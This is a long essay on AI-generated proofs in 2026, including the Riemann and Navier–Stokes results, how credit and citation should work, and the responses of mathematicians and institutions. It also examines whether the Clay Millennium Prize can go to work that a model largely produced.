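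The Riemann proof is clearly a 4. Its autonomy is harder to rate, and rating the stages separately helps, although the scale was meant for whole results. These ratings rely on Alpöge's account and, for the last row, on Rubinstein's.

| Stage | Who did it | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Alpöge | H |
| Seeing how to extend OpenAI's Landau–Siegel argument | Alpöge | H |
| Moving the ideas from the finite setting to whole numbers | Alpöge and Claude | C |
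| Working out most of the technical argument | Claude | A |
| Writing the 17 million lines of Lean | Claude, with some direction from Alpöge | Probably A |
| Shortening the code to 76,000 lines | Sernau, colleagues and Claude | C |

The overall grade is C4. An AI-generated proof can still get a C, because a model may produce the central argument only after a person has pointed it in the right direction. A proof in which a person did nearly everything, except for one essential lemma from a model, would also get a C, so the table of stages is more informative than the grade. An author could print such a table in half a page. It should include a row for earlier sources, because the scale has no place for OpenAI's model, whose argument gave Alpöge his starting point.

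Whether C is right depends on whether Claude needed Alpöge. The best public evidence is the zeta result of August, a by-product of a request to settle the Riemann hypothesis, which Claude could not do then. Three months later it could, with Alpöge's guidance and OpenAI's argument to build on. The model may also have improved in between, so the comparison doesn't show how much Alpöge added. Anthropic could find out more by giving the November model OpenAI's October paper and simply asking it to prove the hypothesis. If it succeeded repeatedly without further help, the rating should be A4.

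## How companies release proofs, and what mathematicians ask of them

Alpöge's work on the Riemann hypothesis began with one of 722 manuscripts that OpenAI posted on October 6, 2026. The manuscripts form 372 families of results (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*), so Aaronson's count of 372 papers evidently refers to the families.

### The October release

Two weeks earlier, on September 21, OpenAI had announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof had solved more than 100 long-standing problems across most areas of mathematics. The announcement did not include the results. For 15 days, anyone working on a well-known problem had reason to wonder whether OpenAI had already solved it. Some of the papers seem to have existed for most of that time, since the names of the files Aaronson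 links to include dates as early as September 23.

OpenAI put the manuscripts in its own GitHub repository, not on arXiv or in a journal. It supplied Lean proofs for many of the results and promised more. Chen reports that OpenAI warns in the repository's introduction that results without a formal proof may contain errors. By mid-November, nobody had systematically run the full set of checks on the Lean proofs.

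There is no reliable count of papers that turned out to be wrong. An AI-generated summary above The Straits Times' *'Breathtaking', 'devastating'* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* article, mentions that some papers were later corrected or withdrawn but gives no number. The reprint appeared on October 10, so the summary could cover only the first few days.

### Priority for the company, checking for everyone else

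By custom, priority goes to the earliest dated public text, no matter how many results the author posts in a day or whether the author understands them. If the proofs are correct, OpenAI gained priority for hundreds of results on October 6, and anyone close to finishing one of them lost the chance to be first.

Checking and explaining the proofs takes far longer than producing them. OpenAI estimates that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, or roughly 1,100 hours for all 372 results. If understanding and writing up each result took two weeks, which is optimistic for the harder ones, the whole set would take one specialist more than 14 years.

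When a manuscript comes without a formal proof, nobody knows whether the problem is still open until somebody checks the manuscript. A student working on the problem may continue only to find that OpenAI's proof was right, or may give up on a problem that nobody has solved. If the proof has a serious gap, whoever fills it has a good claim to the theorem, but colleagues may treat the repair as a detail.

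Someone was already working on one of the problems in the release, the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture implies limits on how well fast methods can approximate the answers to many optimization problems. One is to divide the points of a network into two group so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A fast method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing any higher percentage is NP-hard, meaning a fast method for it would also solve thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

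Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, had worked toward a proof for much of her career. Aaronson, who is married to her, published the text messages she sent him while reading OpenAI's version. She compared it to "something written by someone who's on psychedelics". Many of its citations were irrelevant, and the paper used earlier work without discussing why known impossibility results did not rule this out. She had to ask OpenAI's Astra model for a clear statement of what one central construction achieved, which the model pieced together from claims scattered through the paper.

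OpenAI's model had also proved the conjecture's main consequences without using the conjecture. A mass release of proofs can thus settle related problems as well as the famous one, including some that a specialist might have given to a student. Moshkovitz thought there might be a more natural proof, so she still had something to work on. She could also feel vindicated, since many colleagues had doubted that the conjecture was true.

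Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal had spent decades trying to rule out Landau–Siegel zeros. He told Quanta Magazine that seeing the proof was "quite emotional", in some ways more so than seeing OpenAI's stronger result in the same release, "because it's what I really tried to do". He said that work assuming such zeros exist is "all moot now". Mathematicians had shown that if they did exist, there would be infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 17 and 19.

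Both are established researchers, so losing a problem harms them less than it would harm someone looking for a first job. There appears to be no survey of how many doctoral students or postdocs lost a project on October 6.

Public models have the same effect on a smaller scale. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist at the Collège de France and Cambridge, twice spent considerable time on a problem that GPT-5.6 Pro then solved on its first attempt, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. Gowers was glad to have the answers but found the experience "not particularly pleasant". He had chosen to use the model, whereas Moshkovitz and Granville could not have used the one that beat them, because OpenAI had not released it.

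### Credit for simplifying and explaining

AI-generated proofs are hard to read partly because they put the detail in the wrong places. Tao complains in Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* that a model may write pages about something obvious to a person and then only a few sentences about the hardest step. Someone who rewrites such a proof has to find the hardest step, expand it, and often replace advanced tools with simpler ones.

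By November 5, a month after the release of the Landau–Siegel proof, Ben Green, Bryce Kerr, Jacob Pescador, Kevin Barreto and Roelof van Dijk had all produced new versions. Quanta Magazine described a competition for the shortest and simplest proof replacing the old races for priority. Barreto objected that he had been trying to use more elementary tools and that his proof became shorter as a result.

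Kerr, of the University of New South Wales, generally asks a model for the main ideas of an AI-written paper rather than reading it directly. He then tries to fill in the details himself and goes back with questions when he gets stuck. He compares this to asking a human author to explain a paper.

Such work currently earns much less credit than a first proof. In October, Harvard's Center for Mathematical Sciences and Applications (CMSA) gathered 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry to discuss what should change. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) acknowledges that theorems have been the main measure of achievement in hiring and promotion for decades. The mathematicians want departments to stop giving the most weight to the first proof of a result, particularly when AI tools can produce the argument with little work. They call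 turning a verified AI proof of a significant result into readable mathematics "an important contribution".

They also want departments to value independent proofs and partial progress that overlap with AI-generated work. If a postdoc's nearly finished theorem appeared in the October release, the unfinished manuscript would then still count as evidence of expertise. Departments might also let applicants leave future plans out of their research statements, since a plan can go out of date before the hiring committee meets.

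The participants have no authority over hiring, and their report is too recent for anyone to know whether departments will follow it. It also faces a practical obstacle because models can simplify proofs too, as Green's work with Astra showed. If committees start rewarding short, clear expositions, applicants will be able to use models to produce them in bulk.

A talk followed by questions is better evidence of understanding than a written text. The Harvard group suggests that applicants submit explanatory videos or statements about how they communicate mathematics, but a model can write the statement or the video's script. A committee will learn more by asking the applicant to explain the hardest step at a blackboard. That takes time, and the group admits its proposals may temporarily increase the burden on faculty.

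One of its recommendations is that a new exposition should cite earlier expositions, but a paper that merely uses a result should cite whichever source will help the reader most. A number theorist who needed the absence of Landau–Siegel zeros could therefore cite Green or Barreto and leave out OpenAI's manuscript. This gives people a reason to write good expositions, but it also weakens the link between citation and discovery. If the expositions omit their own sources, neither the company nor the earlier mathematicians whose ideas the model used will be cited. Citing both the readable version and the original would take one extra line.

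### Journals and arXiv

Journals had trouble with AI-written papers before the October release. Simanaitis Says (2026), a blog, quotes a *New York Times* report from June that editors were complaining of a flood of plausible papers whose errors mathematicians found hard to detect. Such a paper can take a referee longer than a correct one, because the referee has to find the mistake before rejecting it.

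arXiv's numbering gives a rough measure of how many papers are posted there. The server numbers new papers consecutively within each month, and the copy of the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* posted in September 2026 has a number above 35,000. In late 2024, arXiv was receiving about 24,000 papers a month. These figures cover every subject and do not show how many of the papers AI wrote.

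The clearest measures so far come from arXiv's computer science section. Besides the one-year ban for unchecked AI output, the section introduced a rule in October 2025 against survey articles and position papers that have not passed peer review. AI had made such papers easy to produce. The rule could affect someone who explains one of OpenAI's new algorithms without adding to it. For mathematics, neither arXiv nor a leading journal appears to have announced a limit on AI-written papers or a special category for human expositions of machine proofs. A few journals, such as the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*, have long published exposition, but they have room for only a small number of articles.

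OpenAI did not submit its October proofs to journals, so the release added no direct work for referees. That work may come later, when people submit their own versions of the proofs. If an editor receives five simplified proofs of the same theorem, there is no established rule for deciding whether the third is new enough to publish. The Harvard group proposes venues dedicated to exposition, where referees would at least expect the theorem to be known already.

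### The Leiden Declaration

Mathematicians had begun to write rules before AI solved any of the famous problems. In September 2025, about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists met at the Lorentz Center in Leiden. A working group of 16 then spent eight months on a declaration, which it published on June 2, 2026. Its endorsers include the International Mathematical Union, the Royal Dutch Mathematical Society and the Mathlib Initiative. It had 4,445 signatories by November 24.

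The working group accepts that models are bad at attributing ideas and concludes that authors must work harder at it. Authors should look for the sources that made a result possible, and they alone are responsible for making the citations complete. If they can't find a satisfactory attribution, they should say so in the paper. Such a statement would have been appropriate in OpenAI's cycle double cover paper, since nobody knows how the model arrived at its strategy.

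The group also opposes using mathematicians' work as training data without their consent, and wants publishing agreements to let authors opt out. It makes the modest demands that companies' collaborations with mathematicians meet the standards mathematicians expect of one another, and that participants be free to speak openly about company policy. The group acknowledges that mathematicians have no recognized role in companies' decisions. It puts more pressure on governments to regulate the industry, and on mathematical organizations to insist that proofs be published in peer-reviewed journals, not just on GitHub or in press releases.

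In profbachman's *The Leiden Declaration*, a critic predicts that AI-generated proofs will outnumber human ones and dilute the credit for human contributions, and sees nothing in the recommendations to prevent it. The critic is right about the overall dilution. If a thousand new proofs all cite the same mathematician, a committee may pay less attention to each citation. But the recommendations could still make each paper fairer to the people whose work it draws on.

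### The Fields medallists' letter

On September 11, three days after OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 Fields medallists released an open letter. Tao's *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) gives the full text and explains that the signatories considered the situation too urgent for a consultation like the one at Leiden. More than 7,000 people signed the letter within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026).

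The medallists argue that solving famous problems was only a proxy for understanding. It was a good proxy because a person could rarely solve one without a new idea, and other mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying that idea until it reached the textbooks. An AI company can produce the solution without the rest of that process. The medallists fear that mass production of "true/false" answers will use up the problems without leaving ideas that people can develop. They add that companies rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to cite relevant work, which raises "severe attribution and plagiarism questions". They call for urgent action in the letter but make no specific demands.

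Gowers agreed that there was a crisis but did not sign the letter. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026), he objects that some mathematicians seek understanding in order to solve problems, and others do the reverse. He counts himself in the first group and didn't want to tell them that their temperament was wrong. He discloses that OpenAI has given him early and free access to models but has never paid him.

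Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that standards of proof have changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, fills thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb. An AI's proof may likewise need a whole community to interpret it. The precedent is weaker on credit, because the people who wrote the classification understood their own parts and could answer for them.

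The biologist and mathematician Lior Pachter accepts the medallists' description of the companies but not of mathematics. *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else* (Pachter, 2026) disputes their statement that the profession nurtures students and ideas with great care. It also points out that people who complained about rushed announcements had released their own letter in a hurry. The first objection matters more. If mathematics already rewarded solved problems more than teaching and explanation, as the Harvard group agrees it did, the companies exploited a fault in the profession that they didn't create.

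### The advisory group and the Association for Human Mathematics

OpenAI responded to the letter by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. The mathematicians chose instead to form an independent body, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members include Gowers, the physicist Edward Witten and Martin Hairer, who had signed the letter. Hairer stresses in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026) that the members are unpaid and that, apart from ordinary confidentiality, they have signed nothing that limits what they may say in public.

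On September 29, AGMAI published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, which asked companies to stop in-house testing of advanced problems and to responsibly release any significant results they already had as soon as possible. OpenAI released its results a week later.

The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) launched in the same week as the medallists' letter. Naomi Sweeting of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, one of the letter's first signatories, told Howlett that many mathematicians had come to see the relationship with AI companies as "both harmful and short-sighted" (*25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline*). On October 7, the AHM condemned the release in a text now in its *Statements* (2026). "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done," it wrote, calling the posting of over 700 files a demonstration of power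 rather than scholarship. It urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

The association overstated its case when it accused OpenAI of "total disregard" for research norms because the company had ignored AGMAI's request to stop. OpenAI did ignore that request, and in its announcement it defended continued testing on internal models. But it followed the advice to release existing results promptly and adopted several smaller recommendations.

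Aaronson thinks people were right to mock the sentence about not asking, and imagines G. H. Hardy making the same complaint to Srinivasa Ramanujan. Ramanujan, then a clerk in Madras, sent Hardy pages of remarkable formulas in 1913, mostly without proofs. The comparison also supports the Harvard group's case, because other mathematicians spent much of the following century proving and explaining his formulas, and the profession credited them for it.

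Aaronson also argues that anyone may solve an open problem, even a hated corporation. He says a ban could not be enforced once any subscriber could use a model this capable. He adds that the association had not explained why holding back would benefit the public rather than mathematicians' careers.

A proof can benefit the public because one person can use a theorem without leaving less for anyone else. Even an unreadable proof can be useful if it is correct. In 2007, Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could carry out any quantum operation efficiently if it could consult a suitable black box. Most specialists expected the answer to be no, but OpenAI's model proved that it is yes, so people can stop trying to prove the opposite.

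Most of the practical benefit of AI-generated proofs depends on people or other models understanding the ideas, as Aaronson himself says. The medallists worry about students partly for this reason, since somebody has to acquire the expertise. Aaronson is right that a problem does not belong to those who have worked on it longest. That is a good argument for letting companies publish, but it does not excuse confusing citations or leaving volunteers to explain the proof. Aaronson also wants mathematicians to press the companies to behave better.

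### What the companies have adopted

AGMAI made the most detailed proposals, and OpenAI acknowledged drawing on them.

| AGMAI's request | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|
| No testing of advanced problems on models outsiders can't use | Declined |
| Cite the papers that introduced the ideas, even if the model found them independently | Better citations promised for future releases |
| Write each proof as a conventional, readable paper | Better exposition promised for future releases |
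| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | Used its own repository and is exploring others |
| Publish the model's name, the prompts and a summary of its reasoning for each result | Summaries for 10 results; model described only as internal |
| Publish the time taken and estimated cost for each result | Estimates of computing in terms of ChatGPT Pro use |
| Supply formal proofs as far as possible | Supplied for many results, with more promised |
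| Report how many comparable problems the model failed to solve, and how staff chose the problems | Statistics on attempted problems |
| Pay for work on human understanding | Workshops, conferences and special programs promised |

OpenAI mostly adopted the norms that took little effort. It can take computing estimates and failure statistics from its own records, but good citations need days of a specialist's attention. Its promise to do better next time doesn't fix the 722 manuscripts already public. Monash Lens reported that the company published a statement in August on its "responsibility to the mathematical community" that acknowledged concerns about attribution, so it knew of the problem before the October release.

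The promised funding could help with explanation, but AGMAI wants existing nonprofit institutions to decide who receives such money. Otherwise a company could pay people to study the results that best advertise its model. OpenAI's announcement does not specify who will choose the recipients.

The mathematician Matteo Capucci (2026) summarizes AGMAI as saying that companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equitable access to their best models than by solving problems themselves. The October model needed three hours of computing per result, so with access to it, many specialists could have run it on their own problems and decided how to present the answers. OpenAI has offered 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models, but not to its internal ones.

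Anthropic's Riemann release in November fully met the request for a formal proof, but it came without the prompts or a readable paper. Google DeepMind had followed some of these norms months before AGMAI proposed them. Its team working on the Erdős problems searched the literature before publishing and reported how many answers were wrong.

The Leiden working group and the medallists do not ask companies to contact people working on a problem before publishing, or to agree on a delay with them. AGMAI's call for release as soon as possible leaves little time for either. Companies have done both at times. OpenAI offered to let Buckmaster and Alpöge publish their Euler result first, and Anthropic gave outside cryptographers two weeks with its lattice results. A similar notice period before the October release would have let Moshkovitz post any partial results she had under her own name, and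 perhaps point out the irrelevant citations.

A long delay would do harm because everyone outside the arrangement would keep working on a solved problem, but a delay of two or three weeks would waste little of their time. Deciding whom to contact is harder. A company can find the people who have published on a problem, but not a student who has discussed an idea only with an adviser.

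## Who can win a prize for an AI-generated proof

A company gets priority for a proof as soon as it posts the proof, even on its own website, but winning a Millennium Prize takes years. The Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, offered seven of these $1 million prizes in 2000 and has awarded only one, for the Poincaré conjecture. In autumn 2026 AI models helped settle two more of the seven problems, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, and the institute has not decided whether to pay anyone for them.

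### The rules, step by step

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) requires a solution to be complete and to answer the official description of the problem. The solution must also have appeared in a "Qualifying Outlet" at least two years earlier and have won general acceptance among mathematicians worldwide. The institute's board approved the current rules in September 2018.

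A qualifying outlet is normally a refereed journal of worldwide repute. It needs named editors, a published process by which experts verify papers, and a place in MathSciNet, a database of mathematical literature. OpenAI's GitHub repository and Alpöge's personal website are far from meeting these conditions. But the institute can relax them if experts it chooses advise that a published solution is likely to be correct. Experts could easily give that advice about a formal proof that has passed every check.

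The two-year wait starts with the qualifying publication. If the institute accepted the original releases as publication, the wait would end on September 8, 2028 for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and on November 20, 2028 for the Riemann proof. If it requires a journal, the wait starts only when one publishes a proof.

To judge general acceptance, the institute may look at articles and books by independent researchers, conferences, other awards, and anything else that indicates a consensus. If it then thinks the solution deserves detailed study, it appoints a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area. The committee reports to the institute, which makes the final decision.

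The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* says that the institute does not accept direct submissions. The institute also refuses requests to recognize a solution, on the grounds that a plausible one would be "effectively unmissable". OpenAI's offer to suggest Buckmaster and Alpöge for a Millennium Prize would therefore have had no formal effect.

The institute can give the whole prize to one person, divide it among several solvers or their heirs, or give it to nobody. It promises to pay special attention to whether a solution "depends crucially on insights published prior" to it. If so, the institute can mention the earlier work in the citation or give its author a share. If it can't decide who deserves credit, it may withhold the prize, and it will reconsider only if new information emerges and another two years pass. Its deliberations normally stay secret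 for 50 years, and unsuccessful candidates get no explanation.

"Any person" may win, with a few exceptions such as the institute's directors and scientific advisers. The rules don't define "person", but they cite a section of US tax law in which the word covers companies as well as human beings. They also bind anyone seeking a prize "for itself and its property", which is legal wording for organizations. Although the rules also mention heirs, which companies don't have, a company is probably eligible. An AI model is neither a human being nor a company, and it could not own the money.

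The tax provision also excludes large donors to the institute, so an AI company that gave it a lot of money could make itself ineligible.

### The Poincaré precedent

The Poincaré conjecture, posed in 1904, is that a finite three-dimensional space with no edge is a sphere, apart from stretching and bending, if every loop in it can shrink to a point. In 1982 Richard Hamilton introduced the Ricci flow, an equation that evens out a space's curvature much as heat spreads through metal. The conjecture would follow if the flow always made such a space round, but parts of the space can pinch into thin necks first, and the flow breaks down there.

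Grigori Perelman worked out what these necks look like and how to cut them out and restart the flow. He posted the argument on arXiv in 2002 and 2003 and never submitted it to a journal. Several teams then spent years writing out the details. In March 2010, the institute awarded Perelman the whole prize.

Grigori Perelman declined the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize for proving the Poincaré conjecture. According to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), he objected that the institute had not also given the prize to Richard Hamilton, whose work he considered important to his own. He had already turned down a Fields Medal. The institute used the money to fund a temporary post for young mathematicians in Paris, rather than giving it to Hamilton or the people who had explained the proof.

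The precedent favors whoever took the decisive step, even if others had to make it understandable. The precedent is less helpful when a model took many of the steps.

### What the institute has said about AI

The institute made its first statement on September 10, two days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. The institute acknowledged the excitement and said it hoped that analysis of the new ideas would lead to human understanding.

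The second came on December 4. In *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute called the Riemann announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance". It acknowledged that it had devised the rules when formal verification was much less developed, but held that their principles, which concern correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding", remain valid. It also expected that reaching "the required state of rigorous human understanding" would be arduous.

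"Required" is a strong word here, because the rules call for general acceptance and do not mention understanding. Until recently, though, mathematicians could hardly accept a proof that no expert had understood. The statement does not specify who would get the money, or whether a model's part in the work counts against anyone.

Martin Bridson, the institute's president, told the BBC, "We haven't decided," according to Forshaw. He said that the rules came from "a pre-AI era" and that conversations were continuing.

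### Who could win for the Riemann hypothesis

The theorem in the Lean code matches the official problem, so the difficulties are publication, acceptance and credit.

Alpöge has the best claim of any individual because he chose the problem and guided Claude's work on it. No rule requires a solver to work alone or without a machine. Mathematicians credit Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken with proving the four-color theorem in 1976, even though they relied on a computer. But their computer only carried out a search they had designed, whereas Claude came up with ideas that Alpöge had not expected.

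The Clay prize is for solving a problem, which is different from building a tool that helps solve it. This weakens any claim Anthropic could make on the grounds that it built Claude, paid for the computing and employs Alpöge. The Nobel committee gave Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind a share of the 2024 chemistry prize for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, but that award honored the system itself. Alpöge's employment contract might still entitle Anthropic to money that the institute awards him. Anthropic does not appear to have said publicly whether it would accept the prize, decline it or give the money away.

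The people who later explain the proof have a good claim to the prize if the rules are read literally. If a group of number theorists published the first complete, readable proof in a journal, their paper would be the published solution, and Alpöge's release would be earlier work it depends on. Rubinstein's guide would not qualify, because it leaves 13 statements unproved. The institute is unlikely to read its rules this way, since it gave nothing to the people who explained Perelman's work. But the people who explain the Riemann proof may have to do much more than fill in details, and in that case the institute could treat them as joint solvers.

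OpenAI could also receive a share of the prize, even though its rival proved the theorem, if the institute decided that the Riemann proof depends crucially on OpenAI's October proof about Landau–Siegel zeros. Sergei Stepanov, whose method Alpöge built on, would have at least as good a claim to a mention in the citation.

Finally, the institute may award the prize to nobody. It may be unable to tell how much of the proof came from Alpöge and how much from Claude, and uncertainty about credit is enough reason to withhold the prize. Anthropic could reduce that risk by publishing the prompts and outputs. On the present evidence, Alpöge is the most natural winner once a suitable version of the proof is published, but the institute has not indicated that it agrees.

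### Who could win for Navier–Stokes

This prize has two candidate proofs, OpenAI's from September and Buckmaster and Alpöge's from November. The official description in Fefferman's *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation* (2022) allows an outside force, so OpenAI's use of one does not rule out its proof.

To prove statement C, the version with a force, a solver has to supply a smooth starting flow and a smooth force that both fade quickly at large distances, and then show that no solution with bounded energy stays smooth forever. OpenAI starts with a fluid at rest, applies a smooth force, and obtains a flow that blows up while its energy stays finite.

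That covers one solution, but statement C is about all of them. Two smooth, finite-energy solutions with the same initial conditions and the same force must be identical for as long as both last. A second solution that stayed smooth past the blow-up time would have to match the first until then, but its speed would then become infinite too, so it could not stay smooth.

The November proof, which needs no outside force, also establishes C. Some mathematicians care mainly about fluids with no outside force and may prefer this proof. The institute can decide whether a result satisfactorily answers the official question, but it would have difficulty rejecting the September proof for using an outside force. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine in September that he "was thrilled that the problem was solved".

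The 2018 rules don't require a winning solution to be the first correct one, although Metz describes the prize that way in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. Buckmaster and Alpöge could therefore win, either alone or as joint solvers, for a proof they released 11 weeks after OpenAI's.

OpenAI has said that it does not intend to claim the prize. Nobody can claim one, so OpenAI presumably means that it would decline if the institute offered. It can afford to decline, since the Daily Baltic article puts the cost of the run at $10 million or more, although Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated only several million. Separately from the prize, OpenAI pledged $5 million to a mathematics foundation in October, as reported in Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026).

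The institute could in principle honor OpenAI's staff instead of the company. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) points out that the paper lists OpenAI as its author but acknowledges that mathematicians and models worked together. But it would be hard to call the staff solvers. Dan Roberts, one of the researchers, told Metz that they were like a bumblebee, "cross-pollinating across different groups" of agents.

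Buckmaster and Alpöge have a much simpler claim to a prize for the November proof because the paper is under their own names. If the institute awarded Millennium Prizes for both that proof and the Riemann proof, Alpöge could win a share of each.

The choice of proof also affects which earlier contributors might share the prize. If the institute honors the September proof, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa have a strong case for a share because of their earlier work on blow-up with a force. If it honors the November proof, Thomas Hou and Guo Luo might have the better case, because that proof is closer to their work. The institute could avoid Perelman's complaint by dividing the prize among the people who wrote the two proofs and those whose work they built on, though each share might be small.

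### Other awards

The International Mathematical Union awards the Fields Medals every four years and gave the latest ones in July 2026, before either proof. The union does not appear to have published a rule on AI. It may not need one as urgently as the Clay institute does, because the medal is for a young mathematician's work as a whole. Before the next medals in 2030, the selection committee will have to judge how much of each candidate's work came from a model.

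Paul Erdős offered cash prizes for solving many of his problems, including $500 for the conjecture about unit distances that OpenAI disproved in May. His friend Ronald Graham paid the winners from Erdős's death in 1996 until his own in 2020. There seems to be no stated policy on AI solutions. The sums are mostly small, and many winners framed the check instead of cashing it, so whether an AI-generated proof can win is mainly a question of honor.

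Some newer prizes were designed for AI. In 2023 the trading firm XTX Markets created the AIMO Prize for publicly shared models that can solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The money goes to the teams that build the models.

### Should a prize depend on human understanding?

The case for requiring understanding is that the Millennium Prizes were meant to promote it, so paying for an answer alone would reward the part of the work that the institute cared about least. The institute wanted the problems to focus a struggle "to deepen our human understanding of mathematics", and it expected a solution to bring new methods. Terence Tao told Metz that people learn from the effort of solving a problem, as they get stronger from lifting weights, and that AI is like a machine that lifts the weights for them.

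However, the institute offered $1 million for a solution and published its conditions. Someone who has met those conditions can fairly complain if the institute adds another after seeing the proof. The institute chose to use a famous problem as a stand-in for understanding, so it should bear the cost if solving the problem no longer brings that understanding. The proofs are also more certain to be correct than most proofs that referees approve.

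The rules already require general acceptance, so it is reasonable to delay the prize until mathematicians in general understand the proof. Perelman waited more than seven years while others worked through his preprints. Refusing Alpöge the prize because he could not follow the whole Riemann proof when he released it would add a new condition, since the rules do not require the solver to understand the proof. The December statement is about understanding among mathematicians, so it is compatible with paying Alpöge eventually.

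The case would be harder to decide if mathematicians used the theorem for years, wrote articles and held conferences about it, and still could not explain why it was true. They would have accepted it according to the evidence listed in the rules, but might not have according to the standard in the December statement.

The institute could legally take either view. It has reserved the right to interpret and change the rules, and a disappointed candidate who sued would probably have to show that it had acted in bad faith. Four of the problems, including P versus NP, are still unsolved. If the institute wants to make human understanding a condition for those prizes, it can do so now, before anyone has a solution and could object to the change.
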